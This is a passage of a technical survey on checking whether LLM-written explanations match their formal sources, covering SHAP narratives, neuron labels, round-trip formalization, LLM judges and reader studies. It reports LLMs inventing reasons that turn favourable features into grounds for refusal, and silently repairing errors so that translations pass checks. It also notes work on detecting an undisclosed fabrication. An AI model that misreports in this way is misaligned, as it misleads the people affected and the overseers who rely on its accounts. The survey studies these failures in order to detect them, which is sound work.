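The earlier experiment used falsified tables, but *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) found the same behavior with real ones. The researchers took 100 people with unfavorable predictions from each of four datasets, on credit, employment, school results and law school. Five LLMs explained the predictions to them as refusals of credit, promotion or admission, or as orders to take remedial classes. The evaluator came from a company whose models had written none of the narratives, and its extractions were fully correct in 94 of the 100 narratives the researchers checked by hand.

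| Model | Signs right | Ranks right | Values right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

Of the sign errors, 86% presented a point in the person's favor as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. The two small models made this error on more than half of the favorable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it on 3%.

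The models did much worse on some surprising findings than their averages suggest. In the German credit data, having no checking account, no known savings or a "critical" credit history all counted in the applicant's favor. GPT-4o mini never described these correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80–94% of the time, well below their overall scores.

The errors also affected some groups more than others. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with commitment. A larger share of women than men had experience in that range (53% against 26%), so the model got the sign of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men.

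Young employees were at a similar disadvantage. When the researchers relabeled them as older and changed nothing else, accuracy barely changed, from 34% to 32%. Length of experience triggered the problem, not the age in the prompt, so removing age or sex from the prompt would not fix it.

Sometimes the outcome itself was surprising. For a third of the students, all three of the main features pointed towards passing, so nothing in the table justified remedial classes. In these cases, the two Mistral models described strengths as risks. One narrative, written for a student who had never failed a class, said "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini wrote to some employees with outside job offers that they had received few offers, and suggested that this might reflect a lack of confidence in their current role.

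These three SHAP studies all come from the University of Antwerp and share an author, so replication elsewhere would be useful. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than any of those tested and may make even fewer errors. But organizations that want to keep personal data on their own computers often choose small models, so if one of them refuses someone credit, that person could get the least faithful explanation.

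### What three fields leave out

A narrative can score perfectly on rank, sign and value and still mislead. Suppose the text about the student said, "The two past failures raised the chance, because the student learned from them." The sign is right, but the reason is invented, since nothing in the table explains why failures helped. If someone coded the column backwards, the invented reason makes the reader less likely to look for the error.

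Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested whether perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text, could detect bad reasons. They rewrote 47 reasons by hand to make them unreasonable, and perplexity rose for 42. Perplexity was much less useful on the narratives from altered tables. For two of the four LLMs, the reasons in those narratives had lower perplexity than the ordinary ones. A capable model asked to justify something odd produces a reason that sounds natural, so a test of how natural it sounds is bound to miss it.

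Missing caveats don't affect the scores either. SHAP values describe how a model reached its prediction, not how the world works. "Past failures raised the model's estimate" is faithful, while "past failures improve your chances" omits that caveat, which could have bad consequences. The scores don't distinguish them because both give the feature a positive sign. The scores also ignore size, so a narrator could call +0.12 enormous and −0.08 tiny and still have them in the right order.

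### Describing the inside of a model

LLMs also describe parts of other neural networks, where surprises are common and few readers can check the text. The source is typically a record of how strongly a neuron, one of the network's small computing units, responds to each word in a set of passages. One LLM writes a description, such as "responds to names of cities in Texas", and a second LLM predicts the responses from the description alone. *NeuronScope* (2026) formally defines the score as the correlation between the predicted and real responses. It is 1 for a perfect match, around 0 for no relation, and negative if the description has the pattern backwards.

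Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, extended this to signed data about groups of neurons in the model Llama 3.1 8B. For each group, they calculated how much every input word contributed to its activity and how much the group raised or lowered each possible next word. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they compared LLM descriptions of eight groups with an expert's:

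| Description of | Expert | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| What the group does to the output | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The LLM had an advantage because the researchers generated 20 candidates for each description and kept the highest-scoring one. An LLM also made the predictions, and another LLM's phrasing may be easier for it to use.

Arora and colleagues also checked the descriptions by intervening in the model. Llama normally answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. When they switched off the group labeled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, as the label would suggest. They then studied a prompt that leads the model to give dangerous advice about pills in 28% of its answers. These are three of the groups they tested:

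| Label | Harmful answers, group switched off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label fits the results. The second suggests that its neurons prevent harm, but switching them off eliminated the harmful answers. The third suggests that its neurons cause harm, but switching them off made harmful answers more common. Switching off neurons can have side effects, and a label may describe what activates a group more accurately than what the group does. Still, anyone who relied on the second label to make the model safer would probably strengthen the wrong neurons.

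Some scores not based on correlation are easy to earn without a good description. In a test called fuzzing, an LLM judge reads a passage with certain words marked and decides whether they fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the software behind one public collection marked an average of 3.6 words in the wrong examples and 1.9 in the right ones. Given the number of marks in the wrong examples, a rule that only counted marks got 96.9% right without using any description, compared with 83.8% for the LLM judges.

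Shuffling the descriptions is a useful control. In another test, on passages without such clues, Chen found an average correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions did carry information. Chen shows that the level of a score may reveal little about the text, but doesn't show that published rankings of methods are wrong.

The closest parallel to the altered SHAP tables comes from Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. They tested systems in which one LLM, the verbalizer, receives another model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes a text) and answers questions about them. The researchers first trained the target model on biographies of invented people, then asked the verbalizer where each person came from. One method gave these results:

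| What the target model had learned | Correct country |
|---|---|
| Countries that suit the names | 72% |
| The same countries, shuffled among the names | 3% |
| Invented names and countries | 0% |

With the shuffled biographies, the verbalizer's answers matched the original countries better than the countries the target model had learned. The verbalizer was mostly guessing from the names. The activations may have held little readable information about the countries, since even a simple classifier trained to find such facts did poorly in a related experiment. But a verbalizer that can't read the country should give no answer, and this one gave the expected country. Li and colleagues used models with about eight billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

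A newer design, the natural language autoencoder, trains the verbalizer to write a description from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly. Some evidence supports their concern. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that ordinary training of this kind increases unsupported claims, and that a training signal covering the whole range of activations compatible with a text limits the increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions could reveal problems such as a fabrication the model had not disclosed. Performance improved early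 in training, but some results got worse with more training.

A narrator that copies every sign correctly can still mislead readers if the signs themselves are wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. The size of a SHAP value correlated moderately with the size of the effect (about 0.26 to 0.28), but its sign had no detectable relation to the effect's direction. A surprising sign in a table of SHAP values could mean that the model behaves unexpectedly or that the table is wrong, and the way to find out is to change the feature and observe the output.

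## Checking a text against its formal source by machine

A SHAP table gives each feature one rank and one sign, so a program can compare it with a text entry by entry. Formulas, proofs and traces are harder to check against, because the program first has to work out the text's claims. Of the four main checking methods, the strongest applies exact rules from start to finish, and the weakest relies on an LLM's opinion.

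| Check | Detects omissions? | Detects polarity errors? | Detects scope errors? | Detects misplaced emphasis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the text with the grammar that produced it | Yes | Yes, unless the grammar's dictionary is wrong | Yes | No |
| Have an LLM translate the text back, and compare the formulas | Unless the LLM restores what is missing | Unless the LLM corrects them | Unless the LLM corrects them | No |
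| Look up each claim with a model checker | No | Yes | If the program reads the claim correctly | Rarely |
| Ask an LLM judge | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### Parsing the text back

In Grammatical Framework, the grammar rules that turn a phrase tree into a sentence also let a program parse the sentence and recover the tree. Informath can therefore produce a sentence, parse it, convert the result to a formula and compare that formula with the source.

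Ranta splits the grammar into a plain core, whose sentences match formulas almost one to one, and an extension with more natural wording. Every extended sentence has a conversion back to the core, called its semantics. If t is the core version of a statement, Informath may produce a variant t′ only if

semantics(t′) = t

"Every natural number is even or odd" meets this condition because it converts back to "for all natural numbers n, n is even or n is odd". Whoever writes the wording rules is responsible for meeting the condition, so parsing the output is a useful way to check their work.

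Parsing can also return several trees. "It is not the case that n is odd and n is prime" has two, which give different formulas. Type checking eliminates some trees, such as those that leave a variable undefined or use a word in a sense that doesn't fit its arguments. If two different formulas survive, the sentence is ambiguous, even if one of them is the source. Informath only ranks such sentences lower, but a stricter narrator could reject any sentence with a surviving formula that differs from the source.

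This check can miss errors in the symbol table, because Informath uses the same table in both directions. If someone has swapped the arguments in the entry for "divides", the generated sentence states the relation backwards. The parser then reads that sentence with the same faulty entry and recovers the original formula, so the check reports a perfect match, and only a person who knows what "divides" means can find the mistake.

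The parser also can't predict misreadings that the grammar doesn't contain. Many logic students took "if" to mean "if and only if", but a parser whose grammar has one meaning for "if" returns only one formula. It can't detect misplaced emphasis either, because emphasis doesn't change the formula.

This guarantee doesn't extend to prose that an LLM writes freely. Informath's grammar covers only part of mathematical English, so it can't parse most LLM paragraphs, and a failed parse doesn't show whether the paragraph is right. Extending the grammar helps only up to a point because, as Ranta notes, ordinary mathematical language has no formal definition, so no automatic procedure can compare every informal statement with its formal version. A developer could make an LLM rewrite each sentence until it parses to the source formula, but the result would contain only sentences that Informath could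 have generated.

### Translating the text back with an LLM

If a grammar can't parse the text, another LLM can try to reconstruct the source from it, as in Rodriguez and colleagues' test on financial workflows. When the source is a formula, the second LLM in this round-trip check translates the text back into a formula, and a solver tests whether the result is equivalent to the original.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied this to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. They started with the text of each law, so they needed one more translation. They translated the law into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did each step in a separate call with no memory of the others. Every prompt included a fixed vocabulary so that both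 formulas would use the same names. The solver then searched for a situation in which one formula was true and the other false, and it reached an answer in every case in under a second.

The lift's rule shows how the check catches a dropped condition. The source is closed ∧ ¬overloaded → runs, but the narrator writes "If the doors are closed, the motor runs." The translator turns this into closed → runs. The solver then finds a situation where the source formula is true and the translated one is false: the doors are closed, the lift is overloaded and the motor is off. From this, the developer can see that the text omits the overload condition.

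The solver can also test each direction separately. Here closed → runs implies the source rule, but not the reverse, so the text is stronger than the source. This usually happens when a narrator drops a condition. Adding a condition would make the text weaker. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, use this distinction to train a system that translates mathematics into Lean. A statement earns half marks for meaning if the implication between it and the correct statement holds in only one direction, and full marks if it holds in both.

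Now suppose the narrator makes the same mistake, but the translator infers from the word "overloaded" in the vocabulary that lifts shouldn't run when overloaded. It writes closed ∧ ¬overloaded → runs. This silently corrects, in the translation only, the error that the check was supposed to find, so the solver reports that the formulas are equivalent and the text passes with the condition still missing.

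The translator's repairs depend on what looks normal. In the railway crossing, the controller orders "raise" when the sensor fails. A round trip would probably catch a narrator that wrote "lower", because the translator would have no reason to change a sensible sentence. A correct text might cause a false alarm if the translator changed "raise" to "lower". We should therefore expect round trips to be better at catching a text that makes a strange source look normal than one that misstates a normal source.

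### How often translators repair errors

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight translators silently correct errors. They took steps from correct mathematical arguments and made them invalid. For example, "if a > b and b > c, then a > c" might become "if a > b and b > c, then c > a". A faithful translation of the altered step must be false, so if a prover can prove the translation, the translator has changed the claim.

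The test uses two rates. In a set of N steps, each with an altered copy:

silent-correction rate = altered steps whose translation is provable ÷ N

error-induction rate = original steps whose translation is refutable ÷ N

If a system translated 1,000 altered steps and the prover proved 240 of the translations, the system's silent-correction rate would be 24%. The true rate could be higher, because the prover might fail to find some proofs. A low rate doesn't establish faithfulness, because a translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would score perfectly on both measures while discarding the content.

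All four models fine-tuned for translation into Lean silently corrected errors at high rates. Those that handled correct steps best were also the most likely to repair wrong ones. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made such silent corrections significantly less often, so a general-purpose model is the safer choice for a round trip.

Some repairs are hard to spot. In one step about a number x with 3^x = 5, Cornish and colleagues changed a correct 45 to 51. A fine-tuned model called Kimina kept the 51 but declared x to be a natural number instead of a real one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became vacuously true, as any claim about such an x would be.

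Formal languages can also lead a translator to correct errors it should preserve. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system for checking students' proofs, experts judged the translations of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithful, a rate more than ten times as high for the incorrect steps. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, that made the dimensions mismatch. Lean wouldn't accept the faulty step, and the system retried until it had corrected the student's mistake.

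In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect. Letting GPT-5.2 retry with Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that Lean accepted by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed a check of their meaning. A round trip can't avoid retries entirely, since the solver needs a well-formed formula. Amrollahi and colleagues allow up to five attempts. A developer can at least log each attempt and compare the first with the last.

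### What agreement and disagreement show

A mismatch doesn't show which translation went wrong. To find out, Amrollahi and colleagues have an LLM compare the stages in order, identify the first faulty one and repair only that. This worked best when Claude made the diagnosis. GPT-5.2's diagnoses were unreliable, and the method lost its advantage over simpler repairs until the researchers used Claude for the diagnosis instead.

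Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either, because both formulas can contain the same mistake. As an independent check, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. By this measure, meaning had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times more in rules that failed the solver's test than in rules that passed. Passing the round trip is therefore some evidence of faithfulness, but some of the rules that passed had drifted too.

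A single successful round trip is also only one sample. *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024) starts from a formula, as a narrator does, and points out that the same model can produce different text or a different formula on another run. Translating the same text back several times would show whether it reliably leads to the source.

Any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, which causes a further problem. "n + 0 = n for every n" and "3 + 0 = 3" are both true, so a prover can derive either from the other without using it. A narrator that replaced the general theorem with the single case would pass an ordinary equivalence test. Jana and colleagues prevent this by checking whether the prover can prove either statement without the other. If it can, they reject the match, unless a simple search has derived each statement by actually using the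 other.

Round-trip checks vary in how much they compare. *ITPEval* (2026) translates theorems into the languages of four proof assistants, back to English and then into formal code again, but checks only whether the proof assistant accepts the code. That test would miss the change to "3 + 0 = 3". *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) cautions that round trips are not always a reliable guide to the first translation. Its own check tests whether every clause on each side has a counterpart on the other. For the lift, that would directly identify the load as the missing part.

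### Using a model checker as an answer key

A round trip still depends on an LLM to read prose. Gross and Spieker avoid this because each of their questions about planning problems has an exact answer. In practice, people might ask an LLM why a policy, which specifies an action for each state, led to a particular action.

A probabilistic model checker first calculates the best achievable chance of reaching the goal from every state, and the effect of every action on that chance. The program then asks ten types of question:

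| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| One state | How likely is success from here? Does every successful run have to pass through here? |
| Actions in a state | Which is best? Which is worst? How do they all rank? |
| A group of states | Does it contain a dead end, from which success is impossible? Does it contain a state that every successful run needs? |
| Two states | Which is more promising? Which is safer? Which one does every successful run need? |

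The seven environments were a slippery grid, the river-crossing puzzle (wolf, goat and cabbage), a water-jug puzzle, a delivery task, stock trading, job scheduling and dam control. Gross and Spieker selected up to 20 cases per question type and favored difficult ones, such as two states with almost equal chances of success. The models answered in a fixed format that a program could mark.

| Model | Passed, difficult cases |
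|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% |
| Random answers | 51% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% |

The smallest model scored below chance because of the choice of cases. On randomly selected cases it scored 55%, against 54% for random answers. Qwen3.5's average covers a wide range of scores, from 99% on the river crossing to 59% on job scheduling, where random answers scored 53%. The river crossing is a famous puzzle, so the model may have memorized much of it. The job scheduling score is more relevant to a company that wants explanations of its own schedules.

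Gross and Spieker call passing the test a necessary condition for faithful explanations. An explanation such as "the robot moved south because going east was riskier" consists of claims about states and actions. A model that gets these facts wrong can't reliably explain the decision on its own, but it might if another program supplied the facts, as in NVIDIA's FVDebug.

But a model could pass the test and still give a false explanation. For example, it could correctly answer that south is the best move from the charging station and then write "because the human zone is in the north". The questions also concern the best possible behavior, whereas the policy being explained may act differently and for different reasons. And a model that marks the right option in a form may still make mistakes when it writes a paragraph.

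A program could use the same idea to check a finished text by extracting each claim and looking it up in the formal source. For the railway trace, it would accept "the gate was up in state 4" and reject "the property failed in state 2". Checking a causal claim takes more work because the program has to compare the failing run with another one, as Groce's method does.

These checks are good at finding false statements, including polarity errors. They miss omissions, because the program only looks up statements that are in the text. Catching omissions requires a list of what the text must include, like the slots in Hattrori and colleagues' templates.

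### When an old judge grades new models

An LLM judge takes the source and the text as input and outputs whether they match. It is the only one of the four methods that can, in principle, detect a missing caveat, an invented reason or a badly chosen emphasis.

The best recent evidence on judges comes from translation in the opposite direction, from English into Lean. Zhang and colleagues collected 227 statements from university textbooks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded each translation from 0 to 10, and a translation counted as faithful if Lean accepted it and both judges gave it at least 9. In a random sample of 59 translations, the rule's verdict matched that of most of the three human reviewers 54 times. The reviewers confirmed 44 of 46 acceptances but only 10 of 13 rejections.

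Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 translations that Lean had accepted. A review found translation errors in only four of them. The reviewers attributed 32 of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, 11 to faulty or unclear textbook statements, and seven to one or the other.

Some of the judge's mistakes were basic. It often rejected a correct statement because the Lean code expressed it in an unusual way. It gave two identical translations grades of 10 and 2. In another case it raised an objection because it mistook a product of two swaps for the inverse of a three-element cycle, when the product was the cycle itself.

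GPT-5.2 had not become a worse judge. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a fraction f of faithful translations and wrongly accepts a fraction m of faulty ones. If a fraction e of all the translations are faulty, then

share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) ÷ [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

With f and m both at 10%, this is what happens to 1,000 translations:

| Faulty translations | Faulty and rejected | Faithful but rejected | Rejections that are real errors |
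|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

As the translations improve, a larger share of the rejections are false alarms. If a narrator revises its text in response to a judge and is already very good, most of the feedback will call for changes to something correct.

The figure of four out of 54 has some weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did the review, so Claude was partly reviewing its own work. On translations that people had already labeled, their procedure found 47 of 57 real errors. If it missed errors at the same rate here, the true number would be about five, which hardly changes the result. Lean also proved the equivalence of nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, and this evidence doesn't depend on reviewers. But nobody reviewed the newer models' translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the study doesn't show how many errors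 GPT-5.2 missed in them.

### Errors that judges share

Judges do miss dropped conditions, especially when the condition is hidden in a definition. According to one textbook statement, a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks almost the same but omits the assumption that the matrices are invertible. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the stated conditions and doesn't contain the identity. Gemini gave the translation 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

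Zhang and colleagues tested whether showing the judge the definitions would help, using 16 faithful translations that the two-judge rule had rejected. GPT-5.2 accepted the same eight with the definitions as without them.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models to mark every step of 200 proofs as correct or incorrect. Each model marked all the steps correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on fewer than one proof. In one set of runs, all four were wrong on the same 26 proofs.

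Some of those 26 may be errors in the answer key. The labels come from Lean and an LLM, without human annotation, and a formal technicality can be mislabeled as a mathematical error. In an early audit, another LLM judge found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labeled incorrect. The researchers then removed the least reliable categories, but problems remained in the others. Either way, agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it seems.

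To build their dataset, Jana and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 turn formal theorems and proofs into English. A separate model, CriticLeanGPT, which was trained to compare English with Lean, checked each draft. Claude revised the drafts it rejected, and people reviewed those that never passed. The researchers used a different model so that the judge wouldn't share the writer's blind spots. That is sensible, but the 26 proofs suggest that different models can have quite a few blind spots in common.

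They also argue that informalization fails mostly by omission or paraphrase drift, where rewording changes the meaning, and that a judge can catch both by comparing the formal and informal versions. They reason that a formal statement already contains every assumption, so the writer doesn't have to guess any. They give no data for this, such as counts of each kind of error or of the drafts the judge rejected. Hattrori and colleagues' calculus experiment partly supports the claim. Without templates, their model left out something necessary far more often than it wrote something false, but with templates, false statements were more common than omissions.

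A separate judge can also fail on very simple cases. Elsewhere in the project, Jana and colleagues used a judge called FormalRx to filter new Lean translations. Seventy of these translations had the conclusion "True" instead of the original theorem's claim, and FormalRx accepted ten of them.

In their final evaluation, Jana and colleagues accept a translation only if all of up to four verdicts are favorable. Two LLMs each compare the Lean version with the original formal theorem, where one exists, and separately compare an English rendering of the Lean version with the English statement. This should let fewer errors through, but it also rejects more good translations. If each verdict independently rejected 5% of good translations, the four together would reject about 19%.

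### Planting errors to measure a check

If a check flags nothing, either the texts are correct or the check doesn't work. To find out which, a developer can take texts that people have confirmed as correct, plant one error in each and count how many of the errors the check detects. Cornish and colleagues did this for translators, and the same approach works for any check on a narrator.

Here are three planted errors in a sentence about the railway crossing:

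| Change | Sentence |
|---|---|
| None | Because the sensor failed in state 2, the order in state 3 was "raise", so the gate was still up in state 4. |
| Delete a premise | The order in state 3 was "raise", so the gate was still up in state 4. |
| Flip a sign | Because the sensor was working in state 2, the order in state 3 was "raise", so the gate was still up in state 4. |
| Swap two causes | Because the order in state 3 was "raise", the sensor failed in state 2, so the gate was still up in state 4. |

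Looking up each fact in the trace would catch only the flipped sign. A round trip that turned the sentence into a list of facts would also catch the missing premise. It would miss the swapped causes, because all three facts are still there and ordinary logic has no connective for "because". To catch the swap, a check has to represent which event caused which.

Suppose a developer tries an LLM judge on 100 texts of each kind and gets these invented results:

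| Texts | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Premise deleted | 55 of 100 |
| Sign flipped | 95 of 100 |
| Causes swapped | 75 of 100 |
| Unaltered | 10 of 100 |

The overall detection rate is (55 + 95 + 75) ÷ 300 = 75% if the three types of error are equally common. If 80% of the narrator's real errors are omissions and the rest are split evenly between the other two types, the rate is 0.8 × 55% + 0.1 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 61%.

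These rates also help to interpret the judge's verdicts on new texts. Let d be the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of new texts that the judge flags. The share e that really contain an error satisfies p = e × d + (1 − e) × f, so

e = (p − f) ÷ (d − f)

If the judge flags 16% of new texts, then the share of texts with an error is e = (0.16 − 0.10) ÷ (0.61 − 0.10), or about 12%. Out of 1,000 texts, roughly 118 contain an error. The judge catches 72 of these, misses 46 and also flags 88 correct texts.

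The estimate is imprecise because ten false alarms in 100 texts are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 17%. At the top of that range, every flag on the new texts could be a false alarm. The developer would need many more unaltered texts to narrow the range. Some should be unusual but correct rewordings, since GPT-5.2 was especially likely to reject those.

Each planted error also has to be real. For example, deleting a premise that the reader can easily recover doesn't make a text unfaithful. When the text corresponds to a formula, a solver can confirm that the change affected its meaning.

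Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. "The sensor was working, so the gate stayed up" sounds odd, and a judge could reject it without looking at the trace. The errors that LLM narrators make when they correct a strange source sound reasonable. A better test for those errors is to change the source and leave the text alone. If the developer edits the crossing's rules so that a failed sensor lowers the gate, and updates the trace to match, the original sentence is still fluent but now false, and a judge can notice this only by comparing it with the source.

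## Testing what readers understand

Automatic checks compare a text with its formal source, but only readers can show whether the text is understandable. Some researchers have asked readers whether they liked a text, while others have had them judge single inferences, compare sentences with pictures, diagnose failures or look for mistakes. A text that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another. For example, an engineer may find an explanation clear and still repair the wrong component.

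### Liking a text

Readers' opinions are the easiest thing to collect. In the ClamNL trial, Alexoudi and colleagues asked readers about readability, level of detail and resemblance to textbook proofs. Readers found the texts coherent and the indentation helpful, and they wanted to be able to collapse parts of deeply nested proofs. These answers are useful for designing the layout. To measure comprehension as well, the researchers could have asked readers where a proof used the induction hypothesis.

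Mohan Ganesalingam and Timothy Gowers asked readers of Gowers's blog to judge proofs by their theorem-proving program alongside proofs by people. If readers can't pick out the program's proof, its style is close enough to a person's. That doesn't show that they understood it, because people also write proofs that are hard to follow. Sounding human was a real achievement for a rule-based narrator. But LLMs learn from human writing, so an LLM narrator could easily pass this test with a wrong proof, however many readers took part.

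Ratings are more informative if they separate style from content. For *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers compared sentences with paraphrases and answered two yes-or-no questions, one about meaning and one about naturalness. A flipped negation, a changed number or an omission that altered the claim counted as an error in meaning, even if the paraphrase sounded natural, but a difference in style did not.

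Under these rules, "The gate stayed up because the sensor was working" would be rated natural but fail on meaning. A single score out of five would not separate the two. The same questions would work for LLM narrators, but the raters would need to be able to read the formal source. Their answers would therefore measure faithfulness, and the intended readers would still need to be tested.

### Following a single step

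An ontology is a formal description of a subject, made up of axioms such as "every lift is a machine" and "every machine has an owner". Programs can derive further facts from the axioms and explain them in English. Nguyen, Power, Piwek and Williams measured how often people accept correct inferences of this kind and used the results to predict how difficult whole explanations would be.

The measure for one type of step is

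ease = people who accept the step ÷ people who judge it

The simplest prediction for a whole explanation multiplies the values for its steps. Take two of the steps that Huang's program derives from the definition of a subset, with invented values:

| Step | Ease |
|---|---|
| a is in U, and U is a subset of F, so a is in F | 0.96 |
| a is not in F, and U is a subset of F, so a is not in U | 0.75 |

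An explanation with one step of each type has a predicted ease of 0.96 × 0.75 = 0.72, so about 72% of readers should be able to follow all of it. An explanation with four steps of the easier type is twice as long but has a higher predicted ease, 0.96⁴ = 0.85. Under PROVERB's way of counting steps, the shorter explanation would have ranked higher.

Multiplying the ease of each step is justified only if trouble with one step doesn't make trouble with another more likely. But a reader who struggles with one backwards inference will probably struggle with the next. For five steps with an ease of 0.8 each, multiplication predicts that 33% of readers will follow everything, but the true figure could be as high as 80% if the same people fail every time. The prediction also leaves out the work of connecting the steps.

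Horridge and colleagues studied justifications, which are minimal sets of axioms that imply a conclusion. They estimated a justification's complexity from its features instead of measuring each type of step. Such an estimate can cover steps nobody has tested, but someone has to choose and weight the features, then check the estimates on readers.

Both approaches need a guard against readers who accept everything. The usual one is to mix in invalid steps, such as "a is in F, and U is a subset of F, so a is in U". If readers accept 90% of the valid steps but also 60% of the invalid ones, the 90% greatly overstates how well they can tell the two apart. An LLM narrator's fluent wording could raise both figures.

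A rule-based narrator with fixed templates uses the same wording every time for a given type of step, so one measurement is enough. For an LLM narrator, researchers would need to average over many fresh wordings. Estimating an ease of 0.75 to within five percentage points requires about 290 readers for each type of step, if each reader judges it once.

### Comparing sentences with a picture

Using sentences to test whether someone understands another sentence is awkward. In an experiment on Rabbit, a controlled form of English for writing ontologies, readers saw a statement and chose the correct paraphrase from four. Kuhn (2009), in *How to Evaluate Controlled Natural Languages*, objected that readers could match patterns of words without understanding them. They could also misunderstand the statement and the paraphrase in the same way, for example by taking "if" to mean "if and only if"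 in both.

Kuhn instead used diagrams of small worlds, with icons for people and objects and arrows for relations such as seeing or buying. Anything a diagram doesn't show counts as false. A diagram can't express a general statement such as "every man loves a woman", so readers have to work out whether the statement fits the individual cases shown.

Kuhn tested Attempto Controlled English, a subset of English that a program can translate into logic. Fifteen people with no expertise in formal languages judged 40 statements about four diagrams, with five minutes for each diagram and almost no explanation of the language. They took 21 seconds on average and gave a definite answer 93% of the time. Of those answers, 85% were right, compared with 50% expected by guessing.

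The mistakes were concentrated in a few statements. Most readers got five of the 40 wrong, and Kuhn could explain four of these:

| Wording | An example about the lift | Why readers go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "or" | "The doors are closed or the motor is running," when both are true | "And" would be more accurate, so the true statement seems false |
| "if", with a false condition | "If the lift is overloaded, the doors are open," when the lift is not overloaded | The statement is true whatever the doors are doing |
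| "nothing but" (two statements) | "The lift carries nothing but parcels," when the lift is empty | Readers assume that there is at least one parcel |

Kuhn rejected the obvious explanation for the first mistake, that readers took "or" to mean "but not both", because nearly everyone correctly judged another "or" statement that would have been false with "and" instead. The last two mistakes involve vacuous truth, as in the crossing where no train ever arrives.

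Without those four statements, accuracy rises to 92%. Kuhn treats them as special cases that would cause trouble in any language, which is fair when comparing languages. But they deserve the most attention from anyone building a narrator, because proofs and model checkers often produce vacuous statements.

Kuhn later compared the language with a simplified version of Manchester OWL, a common notation for ontologies. According to *A Brief State of the Art for Ontology Authoring* (2014), the language was easier to understand. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2015) adds that it was faster to understand, and reports mixed results from experiments on Rabbit. The survey also cites two studies of a simplified English developed by the aerospace association AECMA. This simplified English improved comprehension most for complex texts and for non-native speakers, so a test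 on native speakers with easy texts could miss much of the benefit.

The picture test suits LLM narrators because the answers don't depend on anyone's wording. Researchers could give readers an LLM's account of a trace and ask them to choose the matching animation from several. A wrong choice could mean the reader misunderstood the text or the text was false, so someone would have to check each text against the trace first.

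Kuhn's experiment involved up to 600 judgments, but they were not 600 independent pieces of evidence, because a person who misreads one "nothing but" will probably misread the next. For m answers per person with a correlation of r between them, the effective number is

total answers ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With a correlation of just 0.1 between judgments from the same person, the 600 judgments provide about as much information as 122 independent ones (600 ÷ 4.9). Recruiting more people therefore helps more than asking each person more questions.

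### Diagnosing a counterexample

Feng and colleagues reported how many sentences their explanations of the warehouse robot had and how long the program took to produce them, but they did not test the explanations on readers. As the maps grew from 100 to 2,500 cells, the counterexample grew from 9 states to 99, but the explanation always had three sentences, and the program never needed more than 33 seconds. The computation is impressive, but we don't know whether readers can work out from three sentences what the robot does in all 99 states.

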